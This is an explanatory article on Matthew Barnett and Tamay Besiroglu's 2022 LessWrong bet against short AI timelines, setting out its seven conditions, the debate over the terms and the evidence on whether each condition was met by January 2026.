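# Barnett and Besiroglu's 2022 bet against short AI timelines and how it resolved

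## What was offered in April 2022 and who accepted

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of ability or effect. Forecasters usually give it as a median year, the year by which they think this is as likely as not to have happened. Many timelines concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do, though writers differ widely on how capable it must be to qualify. Someone with short timelines expects very powerful or dangerous AI within a few years, which in this dispute meant three to seven.

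In April 2022, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet money against short AI timelines. They posted the offer on LessWrong, a forum about human rationality and the risks of AI. The bet was that no more than one of seven listed milestones would occur by 1 January 2026 or, at different odds, by 1 January 2030. Two people accepted. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December 2023.

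Both men already knew the subject. Besiroglu had worked on a 2022 paper that measured how fast the computation used to train AI was growing, and his LessWrong profile, Tamay, lists his interests as the economics of computing and big-picture trends in machine learning. Barnett wrote about AI forecasting on LessWrong and later worked at Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI. They kept working together. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) published *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* on the website of their company, Mechanize, in reply to critics who say the company's work will destroy the world.

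### The post they answered

The bet was a reply to *[RETRACTED] It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022), a LessWrong post by a user called Not Relevant. "Retracted" was added to the title later. EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good and has long treated AI as a major risk. The post was up by 8 April 2022. Not Relevant had spent the week reading announcements, including Google's large language model PaLM and new work on robots that take instructions from language models. Marginal Revolution's *When Can/Should We Pull the Plug?* (2022), a blog post from the same month, reproduces a version of the list of announcements that also includes OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2.

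Not Relevant concluded from these that there was a better than 30% chance that the world had entered the "crunch-time section" of a short timeline, with three to seven years left until AI systems reached "extremely dangerous levels of capability". An earlier wording, which a commenter quoted, called this "quite likely" and gave two to five years. Not Relevant reasoned that the pieces for a system capable of long-term decision-making now existed separately, and that a moderate amount of further work might join them. Nobody knew how to make such a system let people turn it off. Not Relevant therefore wanted effective altruists to switch quickly to advocacy among AI researchers, to win restrictions on the use of computing power.

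On 10 April Not Relevant retracted the post, calling it "rash and ill-conceived". Not Relevant withdrew the call to pull the alarm and expressed new doubt that AGI built along these lines would improve itself at runaway speed, which forum members call "FOOM", but did not change the probability given for roughly human-level AGI. Marginal Revolution used the episode to ask, more seriously, what signals people should watch for if they want to act on AI before it is too late.

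Barnett and Besiroglu had by then published their own list of signals. They posted their offer on 9 April, a day before the retraction, when the alarm post had a voting score of about 140. Barnett pointed this out when a commenter accused them of arguing against a position that its author had dropped.

### The terms

Barnett and Besiroglu (2022), in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, called the claim "strongly overstated" and worried that it would push the leaders of effective altruism to act hastily. To make the disagreement concrete, they offered to bet up to $1,000. They would lose as soon as any two of the seven conditions were met, and win if fewer than two were met by the deadline.

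Three of the conditions use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to score AI models. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of 57 academic and professional subjects, MATH is a collection of school competition problems, and APPS is a set of programming problems whose hardest group is labeled "competition-level". A fourth condition concerns the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. The training condition is measured in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations by a computer.

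| Condition | What had to happen |
|---|---|
| MMLU | AI scores above 80% on every subject |
| Training run | A lab spends over 10^30 FLOP, or computing hardware worth $1 billion at cloud prices, on one model (self-driving excluded) |
| MATH | AI scores above 90% without a calculator |
| APPS | AI solves over 80% of competition-level problems with its first answer |
| IMO | AI wins a gold medal on questions clearly absent from its training data |
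| Dishes | A robot reliably washes dishes, unloads an ordinary dishwasher and stacks a cabinet, breaking nothing, in under 120% of the average human time |
| Tesla | Full self-driving makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles |

Behind each line stood a paragraph of resolution criteria, the rules on what would count.

Barnett based the bet largely on exam scores because it had to attract people who disagree about takeoff, meaning the path from strong AI to overwhelming AI. Believers in fast takeoff think that a fairly small program able to rewrite its own code could improve itself into a superintelligence, perhaps before AI has visibly affected the economy. A bet on economic growth would therefore have been useless to them. Believers in slow takeoff think AI must first automate a wide range of work. Barnett thought both groups would expect AI to do well on benchmarks before AGI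 arrived.

Because a payoff many years away is a weak incentive, Barnett and Besiroglu were also willing to use repeated two-year contracts running until the final date, a procedure Besiroglu had recently described. The bets they went on to record each had a single stake and a single deadline instead.

### The odds

The 2026 bet was at even odds, $500 against $500, so each side would break even on average with a 50% chance of winning. The 2030 bet gave Barnett and Besiroglu three-to-one odds, with $500 risked to win $1,500. They would break even on average if there was a 25% chance that at most one condition would occur by 2030, so their opponent needed to be at least 75% sure that two or more would.

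In the comment announcing the takers, Barnett wrote that he thought he would more likely than not lose the 2030 bet, but had accepted it because its expected value was positive. Both could be true because a win would bring $1,500 and a loss would cost $500. If he gave himself a 40% chance of winning, for example, the bet was worth 0.4 × 1,500 − 0.6 × 500 = $300 to him. Any chance between 25% and 50% fits what he wrote. He was speaking for himself, not for Besiroglu, and added that the bet looked less valuable to him than when he had drafted it.

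The odds on the two bets are closer than they seem. Suppose the losing event, the second condition, has the same chance of happening each year until it occurs. If there is a 50% chance that it won't happen before January 2026, there is about a 24% chance that it won't happen before January 2030. A commenter made a rougher version of the same argument, saying that anyone who gives the event a 50% chance by 2026 probably gives it a 75% chance by 2030, and so should be willing to take either bet.

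The counting rule matters as much as the stakes. If the seven conditions were independent and equally likely, each would need only about a 23% chance of occurring by 2026 for the even-odds bet to be fair, and about a 34% chance by 2030 for the other bet. Barnett and Besiroglu could therefore think each milestone improbable and still have a bad bet. In practice the conditions aren't independent, since a model that improves at mathematics tends to improve at programming too. This helps Barnett and Besiroglu somewhat, because when successes tend to occur together, there is a greater chance that almost nothing on the list happens.

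### The takers

Tomás B., a LessWrong user, took the 2026 bet at $500 against $500. Nathan Helm-Burger, who was then posting research notes on how language models work internally, took the 2030 bet. Helm-Burger had first proposed $1,000 against $3,000, but the $1,000 was now split between two opponents, so the stakes were reduced to $500 against $1,500.

The pair could win the 2030 bet only if they had won the 2026 one, so there were three possible results. They could lose both bets and pay $1,000, win only the first and break even, or win both and collect $2,000.

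The offer didn't say how to accept it, which caused a small misunderstanding. One commenter was willing to take the 2030 bet if evidence of a deliberate or coordinated slowdown by the major labs would void it. Barnett and Besiroglu never recorded a bet on those terms. When Barnett conceded in March 2023, a commenter who had thought that replying to the post was enough to make a bet said they had taken it too. Barnett answered that they had only expressed willingness. The commenter accepted this, since they had cared more about the forecast than the $1,000.

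Only two people accepted, which is few for a forum where many members held short timelines, and Tomás B. later remarked on being the only one to accept even odds. The cap on the stakes partly explains this, as at least one reader wanted to bet but thought no places were left. Others disagreed with the takers, including a commenter who worked with robots and predicted that AI would still be unable to meet the MMLU, MATH, APPS, IMO and dishwashing conditions in 2030. That commenter declined an invitation to bet on the prediction. Another commenter thought all seven conditions would be met by 2024.

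### What readers objected to

The sharpest criticism was that the bet didn't contradict the post. Not Relevant had put the chance of being in a short-timelines world at a little over 30%, and someone who believes that has no obvious reason to accept a bet that is favorable only to people who are more than 50% or 75% confident. Barnett replied that the conditions fell well short of AGI, so someone who gave dangerous AI a 30% chance should think it much more likely that two of the conditions would be met. He also pointed to Not Relevant's promise that big changes would be obvious within three years, which the 2026 bet directly challenged. The critic agreed that the probability should be higher than 30% but saw no reason for it to be as high as 70%.

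Suppose a reader puts 30% on dangerous AI by 2030 and assumes that at least two conditions will have occurred in all of those cases. To reach 75% overall, the reader must also expect at least two conditions in about 64% of the cases where dangerous AI does not arrive. Whether that is reasonable depends on how hard the benchmarks are, and hardly at all on how near AGI is. The critic was therefore right that a person could consistently hold the view in the alarm post and refuse the bet.

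Barnett found it baffling that anyone could think AGI was imminent when AI still could not drive well, wash dishes or solve mathematical word problems. Several people thought it could be imminent even if AI could not yet do the first two. One pointed out that an AI might take over every country on earth without washing dishes. The user Not Relevant argued that an AI could be extraordinarily good at software engineering while its model of the physical world remained little better than in 2022, and that robots and cars need excellent video modeling and control. A reader who gave the two physical tasks no chance by 2026 was left with five conditions. If these were independent and equally likely, each would need about a 31% chance instead of 23%. Not Relevant, who was less familiar with the two mathematics conditions, thought only the MMLU and APPS conditions were likely to be met in the scenario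 that had caused alarm, but the bet required only two.

Other readers thought the bettors' own odds undermined their case. One wrote that anyone who accepts even money on AI reaching expert scores across MMLU, 90% on MATH or an IMO gold medal within four years already has short timelines. This reader considered only the Tesla condition weak evidence. Barnett disagreed, saying he expected AI to pass each of these tests well before AGI. He noted that since 2012 AI had kept mastering benchmarks, after which researchers usually devised harder ones. He thought the AGI worth worrying about was AI that could fundamentally transform the world, and he saw "a huge gap" between that and a handful of good scores. His reply is coherent, but it implies that losing the bet would have been only weak evidence against his and Besiroglu's view of when AI would transform the world, even though winning would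 have been strong evidence against imminent AGI.

Another problem, common to any bet on catastrophe, was that a person who thinks AI may end the world by 2030 has little use for winnings in 2030. One commenter argued that Barnett and Besiroglu would therefore have to offer much better odds if they meant to treat a lack of takers as evidence against short timelines.

Readers knew of a partial remedy, which was to pay the pessimist up front, while the money was still worth something. The economist Bryan Caplan had made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk. Caplan paid at the start, and Yudkowsky would pay him back with winnings if the world still existed on 1 January 2030. A commenter suggested that Helm-Burger similarly take $1,000 now and return it with $3,000 on top if Helm-Burger lost. Helm-Burger wasn't concerned about such details. The aim was to show that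 the belief was serious, and the bet was on "frightening progress" by the deadline, not on the end of the world.

Upfront payment has its own weakness, which came up in the same thread. It makes the bet a loan, and the pessimist may find a cheaper one at a bank. A later bet, made in 2024, carried interest of roughly 21% a year above inflation. Greg Colbourn, who thought AGI was at most five years away and doom about 90% likely if it came, agreed to a payment of €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group he supported. In return he promised €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if he or his heirs were alive at the end of 2027. The person who pays first must also trust the other to settle years later.

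Even a reader with no fear of catastrophe could find the 2030 terms unattractive. The taker stood to gain $500 on a stake of $1,500, a return of 33% after almost eight years. That is about 3.8% a year if the taker is certain to win, and one commenter reckoned that index funds would do better. The comparison is a bit harsh, since the published terms required no deposit and the taker could keep the $1,500 invested. Still, a person could agree with Helm-Burger and sensibly decline the bet. The offer's two-year contracts came closest to addressing this objection.

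Barnett seems to have been bothered most by the complaint that the post was misleading because it gave no reasons. Critics wrote that readers would take a popular offer to bet as an argument for long timelines, though it contained no such argument and didn't establish what the leaders of effective altruism should do. Barnett replied that he and Besiroglu had meant it "as a bet, and only a bet", and that fewer people would make bets if each one had to come with hours of written argument. He invited those who wanted other milestones or odds to propose some, having found that good bets on AI timelines are "actually really damn hard" to devise. He did change the title, which had been about what the leadership should do, after a moderator suggested a plainer one about a concrete bet offer, which he more or less adopted. One of the critics replied that the new title made the post much more agreeable.

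## Whether the conditions on exams, mathematics and programming were met

Four of the seven conditions were tests that an AI could take on a computer: MMLU, MATH, APPS and the IMO. For the benchmarks, Barnett and Besiroglu would exclude any result that broke the rules of the original benchmark paper or came from a model trained on some of the test questions. Such training, which researchers call contamination, inflates scores.

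The rule is sensible but hard to apply. Labs rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can seldom show that a model has never seen a public test. Barnett and Besiroglu didn't say whether the taker of the bet had to prove that a model hadn't seen the test, or whether they had to prove that it had. If the taker had to prove it, they could have rejected almost any score. Otherwise, a lab's score would have stood until someone found the test questions in its training data.

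### MMLU

The condition required a score above 80% on every subject, shown in a public document. Several models could meet it together. The record average in March 2022 was 67.5%, from DeepMind's language model Chinchilla, according to CodeSOTA, a website that tracks benchmark scores. OpenAI's GPT-4 raised the record to 86.4% in March 2023, less than a year after the bet.

A high average did not settle whether the condition was met, because a model can have a high average and still score poorly on one subject. A model that scores 87% on 56 subjects and 60% on the last one averages 86.5% but fails the condition.

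Some answers in MMLU's official key are also wrong, which no amount of progress in AI could fix. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts recheck 100 questions from each subject. They estimated that 6.5% of all MMLU questions contain an error. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions did. Many of these errors do little harm, since a model can often guess what an unclear question means. But in 33 of the virology questions the key marked the wrong option as correct, and in four more none of the options was right.

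A model that always picks the right answer when there is one would lose the 33 questions with a wrong key and, barring lucky guesses, the four with no right answer, so it would score 63 out of 100. Even if the 66 virology questions that the experts didn't check are all sound, it would get 129 of 166 on the full test, or 77.7%. To do better, it would have to repeat the key's mistakes, most likely by having memorized the key, which the cheating rule forbids.

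The table applies the same arithmetic to two other subjects. The model scores are the highest that Gema and colleagues listed among ten leading models from mid-2024.

| Subject | Wrong key, per 100 | No right answer, per 100 | Score of an always-correct model | Best model, all questions | Best model, sound questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 33 | 4 | about 63% | 60% | 93% |
| College chemistry | 21 | 2 | about 77% | 65% | 76% |
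| Professional law | 2 | 0 | about 98% | 75% | 77% |

The evidence is firmest for college chemistry, because it has only 100 questions and the experts checked them all. They also agreed more about which questions were faulty in chemistry than in virology, scoring 0.95 and 0.67 respectively on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement.

By mid-2024, models had nearly reached the ceiling that errors in the answer key put on virology scores. The law key was mostly sound, and models fell short there because they weren't good enough yet. Later models may well have passed 80% in law, but a better model can't raise the ceiling in virology or chemistry. The condition was therefore probably still unmet on 1 January 2026, at least for any model that hadn't learned the faulty key. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) introduced a leaderboard that covers all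 57 subjects and includes every raw answer, which makes the condition unusually easy to check.

Some models may have learned parts of the answer key. Gema and colleagues found cases in professional law and formal logic where models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, and suggested memorization as a possible reason.

Barnett later criticized this condition as too easy, because average scores were on course to pass 90% within a few years and he had misjudged the effect of guessing. He had assumed that a model would get 20% by chance, but with four options it gets 25%. The mistake makes little difference. A model that knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest scores *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so it must know about 73% of the answers to score 80%, compared with 75% if there were five options. A commenter also objected that 80% is not an easy score to reach,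 since ordinary people score about 35% and experts about 90%. Barnett was right about the average, but the condition applied to every subject, which made it far harder to meet than he or his critics noticed.

### MATH

The no-calculator rule for the 90% threshold also barred running code. Dan Hendrycks, who led the work on the benchmark, had argued that contestants who can run scripts rarely need to be clever. One reader doubted that the restriction mattered, since an AGI could call a calculator. The rule made sense for a bet on reasoning, though it does little to measure how useful a system would be.

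The record in April 2022 was 6.9%. Alexander Wei, who later worked on OpenAI's mathematics models, had predicted in 2021 that AI would reach 30% by July 2025, and thought other forecasters were too optimistic. He recalled this in a statement quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), a blog post that collected reactions to the Olympiad results.

In June 2022, less than three months after the bet, Google's Minerva scored about 50%. Minerva was a language model with extra training on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. It reached that score by writing many solutions to each problem and choosing the most common answer. With one attempt per problem, it got about a third right.

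After the result, Barnett examined the dataset, which he had not done before betting. He had relied on the paper introducing the benchmark, which described it as difficult, and on examples chosen for blog posts. He found that many problems were routine exercises, some so simple that the website Wolfram Alpha could solve them. The 6.9% record was also less informative than he had thought, because it came from a fine-tuned GPT-2, and nobody had fine-tuned a larger model. Barnett concluded that he had learned mainly that MATH was surprisingly easy, and much less about how good language models were.

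A commenter who expected to win the bet disagreed with part of this. The commenter argued that if better prompting and cleaner data could produce such a jump, models that existed in April 2022 already had much of the ability, and that Barnett should shorten his timelines because he had underestimated those models. Barnett answered that he had already believed models could do routine problems, but had shortened his timelines by a few years because Minerva solved some harder ones, although Google had selected those examples. The commenter proposed a second bet that replaced MATH with another dataset. Barnett declined because he knew of no other good dataset and didn't want to be careless again.

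He later estimated that about 80% of the problems needed only routine methods, and said that a score above 90% therefore required just basic competence at competition mathematics. This slightly overstates the case, because a model that solves every routine problem still has to solve more than half of the others to pass 90%. Minerva, which scored 50%, missed many of the routine problems.

The first score above the threshold seems to be Google's, from May 2024. A version of its Gemini 1.5 Pro model specialized for mathematics scored 91.1% without code or other tools. The model generated 256 solutions to each problem, and a second model chose among them. With a single attempt per problem, it scored 80.6%.

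The terms appear to allow this. Barnett and Besiroglu required the first answer for APPS but wrote no such rule for MATH, and they accepted ensembles of models. Google's system also chose its answer without seeing the key. If the terms had required a single attempt, the condition would still have been met in September 2024, when OpenAI reported 94.8% for o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI used only 500 of the 5,000 test problems, but the sampling error is about one percentage point, too small to put the result in doubt.

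Contamination is a better reason for doubt. OpenAI tested o1 on only 500 MATH problems because its researchers had put the other 4,500 into a training set for earlier work. If o1 also learned from that set, its score would not count under a literal reading of the cheating rule, even though the 500 test problems were new to it. More generally, MATH problems come from public contests whose solutions are widely available online.

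In February 2024, Srivastava and colleagues tried to measure how much memorization had raised scores on MATH. They turned its problems into templates that generate new versions of the same question, and found that leading models' accuracy fell by 58% to 80% on these versions. They expected better prompting to shrink the gap. The finding is a reason to distrust high scores from that period, but the models tested were weaker than the ones that later passed 90%, so we can't infer from it how much of Google's 91.1% came from memorization.

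On an ordinary reading, AI met the MATH condition in May 2024. By July 2025, according to OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, the labs had "saturated" the benchmark and moved on to harder contests (quoted in Willison 2025).

### APPS

This condition had the strictest scoring. A problem counted toward the 80% only if the first program a model wrote for it passed every test case. In April 2022, models were far below that threshold. The models in the original APPS paper solved almost none of the competition-level problems, and DeepMind's code-writing system AlphaCode solved fewer than 10% even with five submissions per problem.

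The AlphaCode paper, which came out two months before the bet, also showed that the benchmark was faulty. APPS problems have an average of only about 20 test cases, which are sample inputs with their expected outputs. If every test for a yes-or-no problem has the answer "yes", a program that always prints "yes" will pass. DeepMind's researchers examined programs that had passed all the tests for APPS problems and found that about 60% were wrong. They generated many more tests for their own dataset, which cut the figure there to 4%.

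Barnett admitted that he had missed this. It made the condition easier to meet than it looked, because the terms required only that a program pass the tests, even if it was wrong. If 60% of passing programs were wrong, a score of 80% would mean that only 32% of the problems had a correct solution. The 60% rate is probably too high for a strong model, since DeepMind measured it on weak models, which write more wrong programs.

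No lab seems to have published a first-answer score above 80% on these problems before 2026. The leading labs had switched to other measures, such as ratings on the contest site Codeforces and scores on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that regularly adds new problems so that models are less likely to have seen them. Without a published score, the condition was unmet regardless of how good the models were.

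In September 2025, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems of the ICPC World Finals, the leading programming contest for university students, 11 of them on the first submission. Those problems are at least as hard as most of those in APPS. Someone could probably have met this condition in 2025 by running a model on that old benchmark, which attracted little interest by then, though a few faulty test cases that reject correct programs might have made the 80% threshold harder to reach.

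### The International Mathematical Olympiad

Barnett and Besiroglu borrowed the rules for the IMO condition from a bet between Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, recorded in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 would be able to win gold at it under contest time limits, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano and Yudkowsky based their terms on the IMO Grand Challenge, an existing proposal that also required the AI to be open source, but Barnett and Besiroglu dropped that requirement.

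Before the 2025 contest Christiano explained in detail how he would judge it, in a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a question on a prediction market. His main requirements were these:

- The developers had to finish the system and choose its settings before 15 July 2025, and could not adjust it after seeing the problems.
- It had 4.5 hours for each day's problems.
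- It could write proofs in ordinary language or in a formal one that a computer checks, but had to settle on a single proof for each problem.
- Only complete solutions counted toward the medal.
- A company could grade its own results if the grading looked defensible, but could not make a hundred attempts and report the best.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had come close in 2024, when they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, a silver medal. They would also have missed the time limit, since they needed two to three days of computation, and experts had to translate the problems into formal language for them.

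In July 2025, Google and OpenAI both reached gold-medal scores on the IMO problems. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reported that Google's model had solved five problems perfectly for 35 points, working in ordinary language within the time limit. IMO coordinators graded its proofs by the same criteria as the students'. OpenAI had announced the same score two days earlier, on 19 July. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that OpenAI had not entered the competition. Instead, three former IMO medalists graded each of its proofs and had to agree on the score.

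Both models scored 35 points, exactly the gold threshold that year. They met Christiano's rule on partial credit because five complete solutions are worth 35 points. Both labs said they had kept to the time limit. The problems were new, so a model built before the contest could not have trained on them, and contamination was less of a concern than for the other three conditions. Google's model explored several solutions in parallel before it answered, but Christiano allowed a system to generate many candidates and pick its favorite.

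Outsiders couldn't verify how the labs had run their systems. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that the conditions of such a test can change its difficulty enormously. If a team leader gives hints, picks the best of six students' answers or quietly withdraws after a bad day, students who might not win bronze could look like gold medalists. Tao declined to comment on any self-reported result whose method the lab had not disclosed in advance. The IMO's confirmation doesn't fully resolve this concern, since it covered Google's proofs and not the system that wrote them. But the results count under the rules Christiano had set beforehand, which gave labs the benefit of the doubt if they made their attempt within a week of the contest and showed no clear sign of having adjusted the system. A commenter on his original post later reported that the market had resolved to yes, with Christiano confirming.

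AI therefore met the IMO condition in July 2025, more than five months before the first deadline. If the MATH score stands, this was the second condition on the list to be met. Few forecasters expected it so early when Barnett wrote the terms. The median forecast for an AI gold medal was 2043 in July 2021 and 2029 in July 2022.

Barnett explained his mistake by saying that Christiano may have exaggerated how hard a gold medal is, a point he credited to Daniel Paleka. A former silver medalist had argued this in a comment under Christiano's post. Computers can solve most IMO geometry problems by turning them into equations and doing the algebra, which already gives them two of the six problems in some years. An AI could then win gold by solving a few easier problems, without solving the hardest one. The commenter thought a specialized system might have scored 35 points this way in 2015.

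The systems of 2025 were far more general than that, but the part about the hardest problem was correct, since neither lab's model solved problem 6. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already do, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. Problem 3, usually one of the two hardest, was also easier than normal, and more than 15% of the contestants solved it. The medal was therefore partly due to a lucky set of problems. At the 2026 contest, however, models from Huawei and Xiaohongshu each scored full marks, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026).

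## Whether the conditions on training cost, robots and self-driving were met

Each of the other three conditions depended on a company doing something expensive or difficult, and then on someone publishing enough detail to prove it, so testing a model could not settle them.

### Training cost

This condition would be met if training a single model passed either 10^30 FLOP or $1 billion of computing at cloud prices. Since labs rarely disclose what they pay, Barnett and Besiroglu set rules for the price. They would use the lowest of the latest prices at Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Web Services (AWS) for a chip able to train the model. They would count in 2022 dollars, which puts the threshold at about $1.1 billion in late-2025 dollars.

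Barnett and Besiroglu would also adjust the cost of runs completed more than two years before the judging, because computing gets cheaper and current prices would understate what an old run cost. They would assume that prices had fallen by 30% a year, or use a credible estimate if that helped the taker more. For example, a three-year-old run that would now cost $350 million would count as about $1.02 billion.

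Only the dollar threshold mattered, because a training run would cost $1 billion long before it used 10^30 FLOP. Epoch AI gives $2 an hour as the general industry price of an Nvidia H100, the chip behind many of the largest training runs of 2024 and 2025. At that price, $1 billion buys 500 million hours, or 1.8 × 10^12 seconds. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, roughly 40% of its theoretical peak, the total is about 7 × 10^26 FLOP. At the same rate, 10^30 FLOP would have cost about $1.4 trillion.

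The 40% is an assumption, and a lower figure reduces the estimate considerably. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed 15% to 35% for most training at two Chinese companies, whose chips have the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and connections. At 25%, $1 billion buys only about 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Where estimates of chip-hours exist, they are therefore a better guide to cost than FLOP.

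The largest training run known by the first deadline was for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the run took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, just under half the threshold. It got the same cost when it instead spread the purchase price of the chips over their useful life and added electricity. Both calculations rely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague, so the true number of hours could be quite different.

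OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was another candidate. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 an hour per H100. Multiplying the three high figures gives almost $1.2 billion, but it's unlikely that all three are right. Middle values give about $400 million.

At the general market price of $2 an hour, no known run met the condition. But Barnett and Besiroglu had specified prices from three cloud companies, whose advertised prices can be much higher. In September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs, an H100 cost $6.88 an hour at AWS, about $11 at Google and about $12 at Microsoft. At the AWS price, Grok 4's training hours would cost $1.7 billion, and the condition would have been met in July 2025.

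Other price lists show rates below about $4.50 an hour, the break-even price for the condition. Another comparison by IntuitionLabs lists AWS at about $3.90 and Google at about $3.00. At Google's price, training Grok 4 would have cost about $740 million. CloudZero lists Google's spot price, a discount rate for capacity that Google can take back at short notice, from about $2.25. Barnett and Besiroglu wrote that they wanted "competitive rates" and would take the minimum, and a lab renting 246 million hours was unlikely to pay the advertised price. The condition was therefore probably unmet on 1 January 2026, though the taker of the bet could have cited higher listed prices to argue that it was met.

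Barnett had expected to lose on this condition. In his later review of the bet, he noted that training computation had been doubling every six months, and thought that he and Besiroglu would "lose this prediction easily" if this went on for another three and a half years, which would mean 128-fold growth. The trend did continue, with Epoch AI finding growth of about fivefold a year since 2020, or a doubling roughly every five months. The cost of training still seems to have fallen short of the condition, probably because a dollar also bought more computing each year.

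There is little sign that anyone has passed the threshold since. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch's estimates of the most expensive run to date, which were still in the hundreds of millions of dollars in July 2026. In December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, released some data about the company's training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Under the worked example's assumptions, training such a model costs less than $140 million.

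The LessWrong user backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training. But someone replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. A lab may also have passed $1 billion in secret, but that wouldn't count until someone produced a credible estimate.

Readers often took the condition to be about buying a big computer. In March 2023 a commenter told Barnett that he might soon lose the bet, because Britain planned to spend £900 million on a supercomputer. Barnett answered that the money had to be spent on a single training run. The commenter quoted the summary of the condition, which included the phrase "hardware that would cost $1bn if purchased", and asked whether the British machine would count if it was running in time. Barnett said no, because the detailed rules were based on the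 cost of the training run.

He was right about the rules, but the summary could easily mislead a reader, and the mistake is a big one. If a $1 billion machine lasts four years and spends 100 days training one model, the run uses about 7% of the machine's life, or $70 million worth of hardware. Final training runs are also a small part of a lab's budget. Denain and Wu report that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went into the final training runs of all its released models.

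### The dishwashing robot

The one-line version of the robot condition required a robot that can "reliably wash dishes". One commenter asked whether a dishwasher would do the washing. It presumably would, since the detailed rules refer to "loading-and-unloading tests". The robot had to load an ordinary dishwasher, unload it, and stack the dishes in a cabinet.

It also had to meet these requirements:

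- It made errors in fewer than 1% of full tests, where an error is anything with a reasonable chance of breaking a dish.
- It took less than 120% of the average human time, which the bettors would look up in a blog post that had timed people doing dishes.
- The dishes started out as they would in a normal kitchen, and nobody had programmed the exact movements in advance.
- A public video or report gave the failure rate and let a viewer work out the time for at least ten dishes.

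In a dispute, Barnett and Besiroglu would email the first author of the video or paper and ask whether the robot qualified.

The limit of under 1% errors per full test is strict. If a full test means putting ten dishes in and taking ten out, the robot handles dishes 20 times per test and can endanger one only about once in 2,000 handlings. A team would need about 300 full tests without an error to be 95% confident that the rate was under 1%, which would take 50 hours at ten minutes per test. One commenter doubted that anyone would run and film such tests within three and a half years, and another thought that a lab might be able to build the robot and not bother.

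It has always been hard to judge the dishwashing condition from short videos. A commenter said that the robotics company Boston Dynamics had claimed in 2016 that its robot could do this, only more slowly. Barnett replied that the company's video showed a robot putting one cup in a dishwasher and one can in the trash, and that the robot's actions looked pre-programmed.

By late 2025 robots could do much more, but they still fell short of the bet's standard. In October 2025 a Wall Street Journal reporter watched NEO, 1X's humanoid home robot, take about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher, which was too slow to meet the bet's condition. A person was controlling the robot remotely, so the demonstration also showed little about what it could do by itself.

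The best demonstration came in January 2026, a few weeks after the first deadline, when the robotics company Figure released a video of its humanoid unloading a dishwasher, putting the dishes away and loading it again. The robot worked without human control and took about four minutes. This is close to the task in the bet, and the speed may not be far from what the bet requires. But one successful run can't establish an error rate below 1%, because a robot that fails one time in ten would still usually succeed. The company also chose the kitchen, so the video is weak evidence of how the robot would perform in others.

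So the condition was very probably unmet on 1 January 2026. It is the only one of the seven where Barnett did not later fault his own reasoning, and he still suspected that he and Besiroglu were "fundamentally right about this one". The commenter who worked with robots had called the speed requirement particularly harsh, and blamed the hardware as well as the software. The commenter expected success by 2030 if the speed requirement were dropped and the dishwasher were known in advance.

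### Tesla's self-driving

Tesla's full self-driving mode had to make fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles. The bettors defined a major mistake as one that a human had to correct because the car would otherwise have grossly broken a traffic law, hit something, failed to reach its destination or put life in serious danger. The mistake rate had to come from a credible Tesla document and cover the normal range of roads and weather. It also had to include mistakes that a human driver had prevented, so Tesla's published crash rates are nearly useless for the bet.

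A car that makes a major mistake every 2,000 miles makes 50 times as many as the condition allows. But if its driver catches all but one in 400 of those mistakes, the car will crash only once every 800,000 miles, which would look respectable next to human drivers' crash rate.

In November 2025 Tesla reported that cars using the supervised version of Full Self-Driving went about 5 million miles between major collisions. This figure doesn't show whether the cars met the limit of one major mistake per 100,000 miles, because we don't know how often the supervising driver stepped in. If one major mistake in 50 ends in a major collision, the cars are exactly at the limit. If drivers catch more than 49 in 50, as attentive drivers probably do, the cars make major mistakes more often than the limit allows.

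Collecting the data would not be hard. Driving 300,000 miles without a major mistake would be enough for 95% confidence, and Tesla's customers together drive that far in well under a day. Someone would have to sort the interventions to find the major mistakes, since drivers also take over when nothing is wrong. But Tesla doesn't seem to have published a rate of major mistakes before the deadline, and without one the condition was unmet, however well the cars drove.

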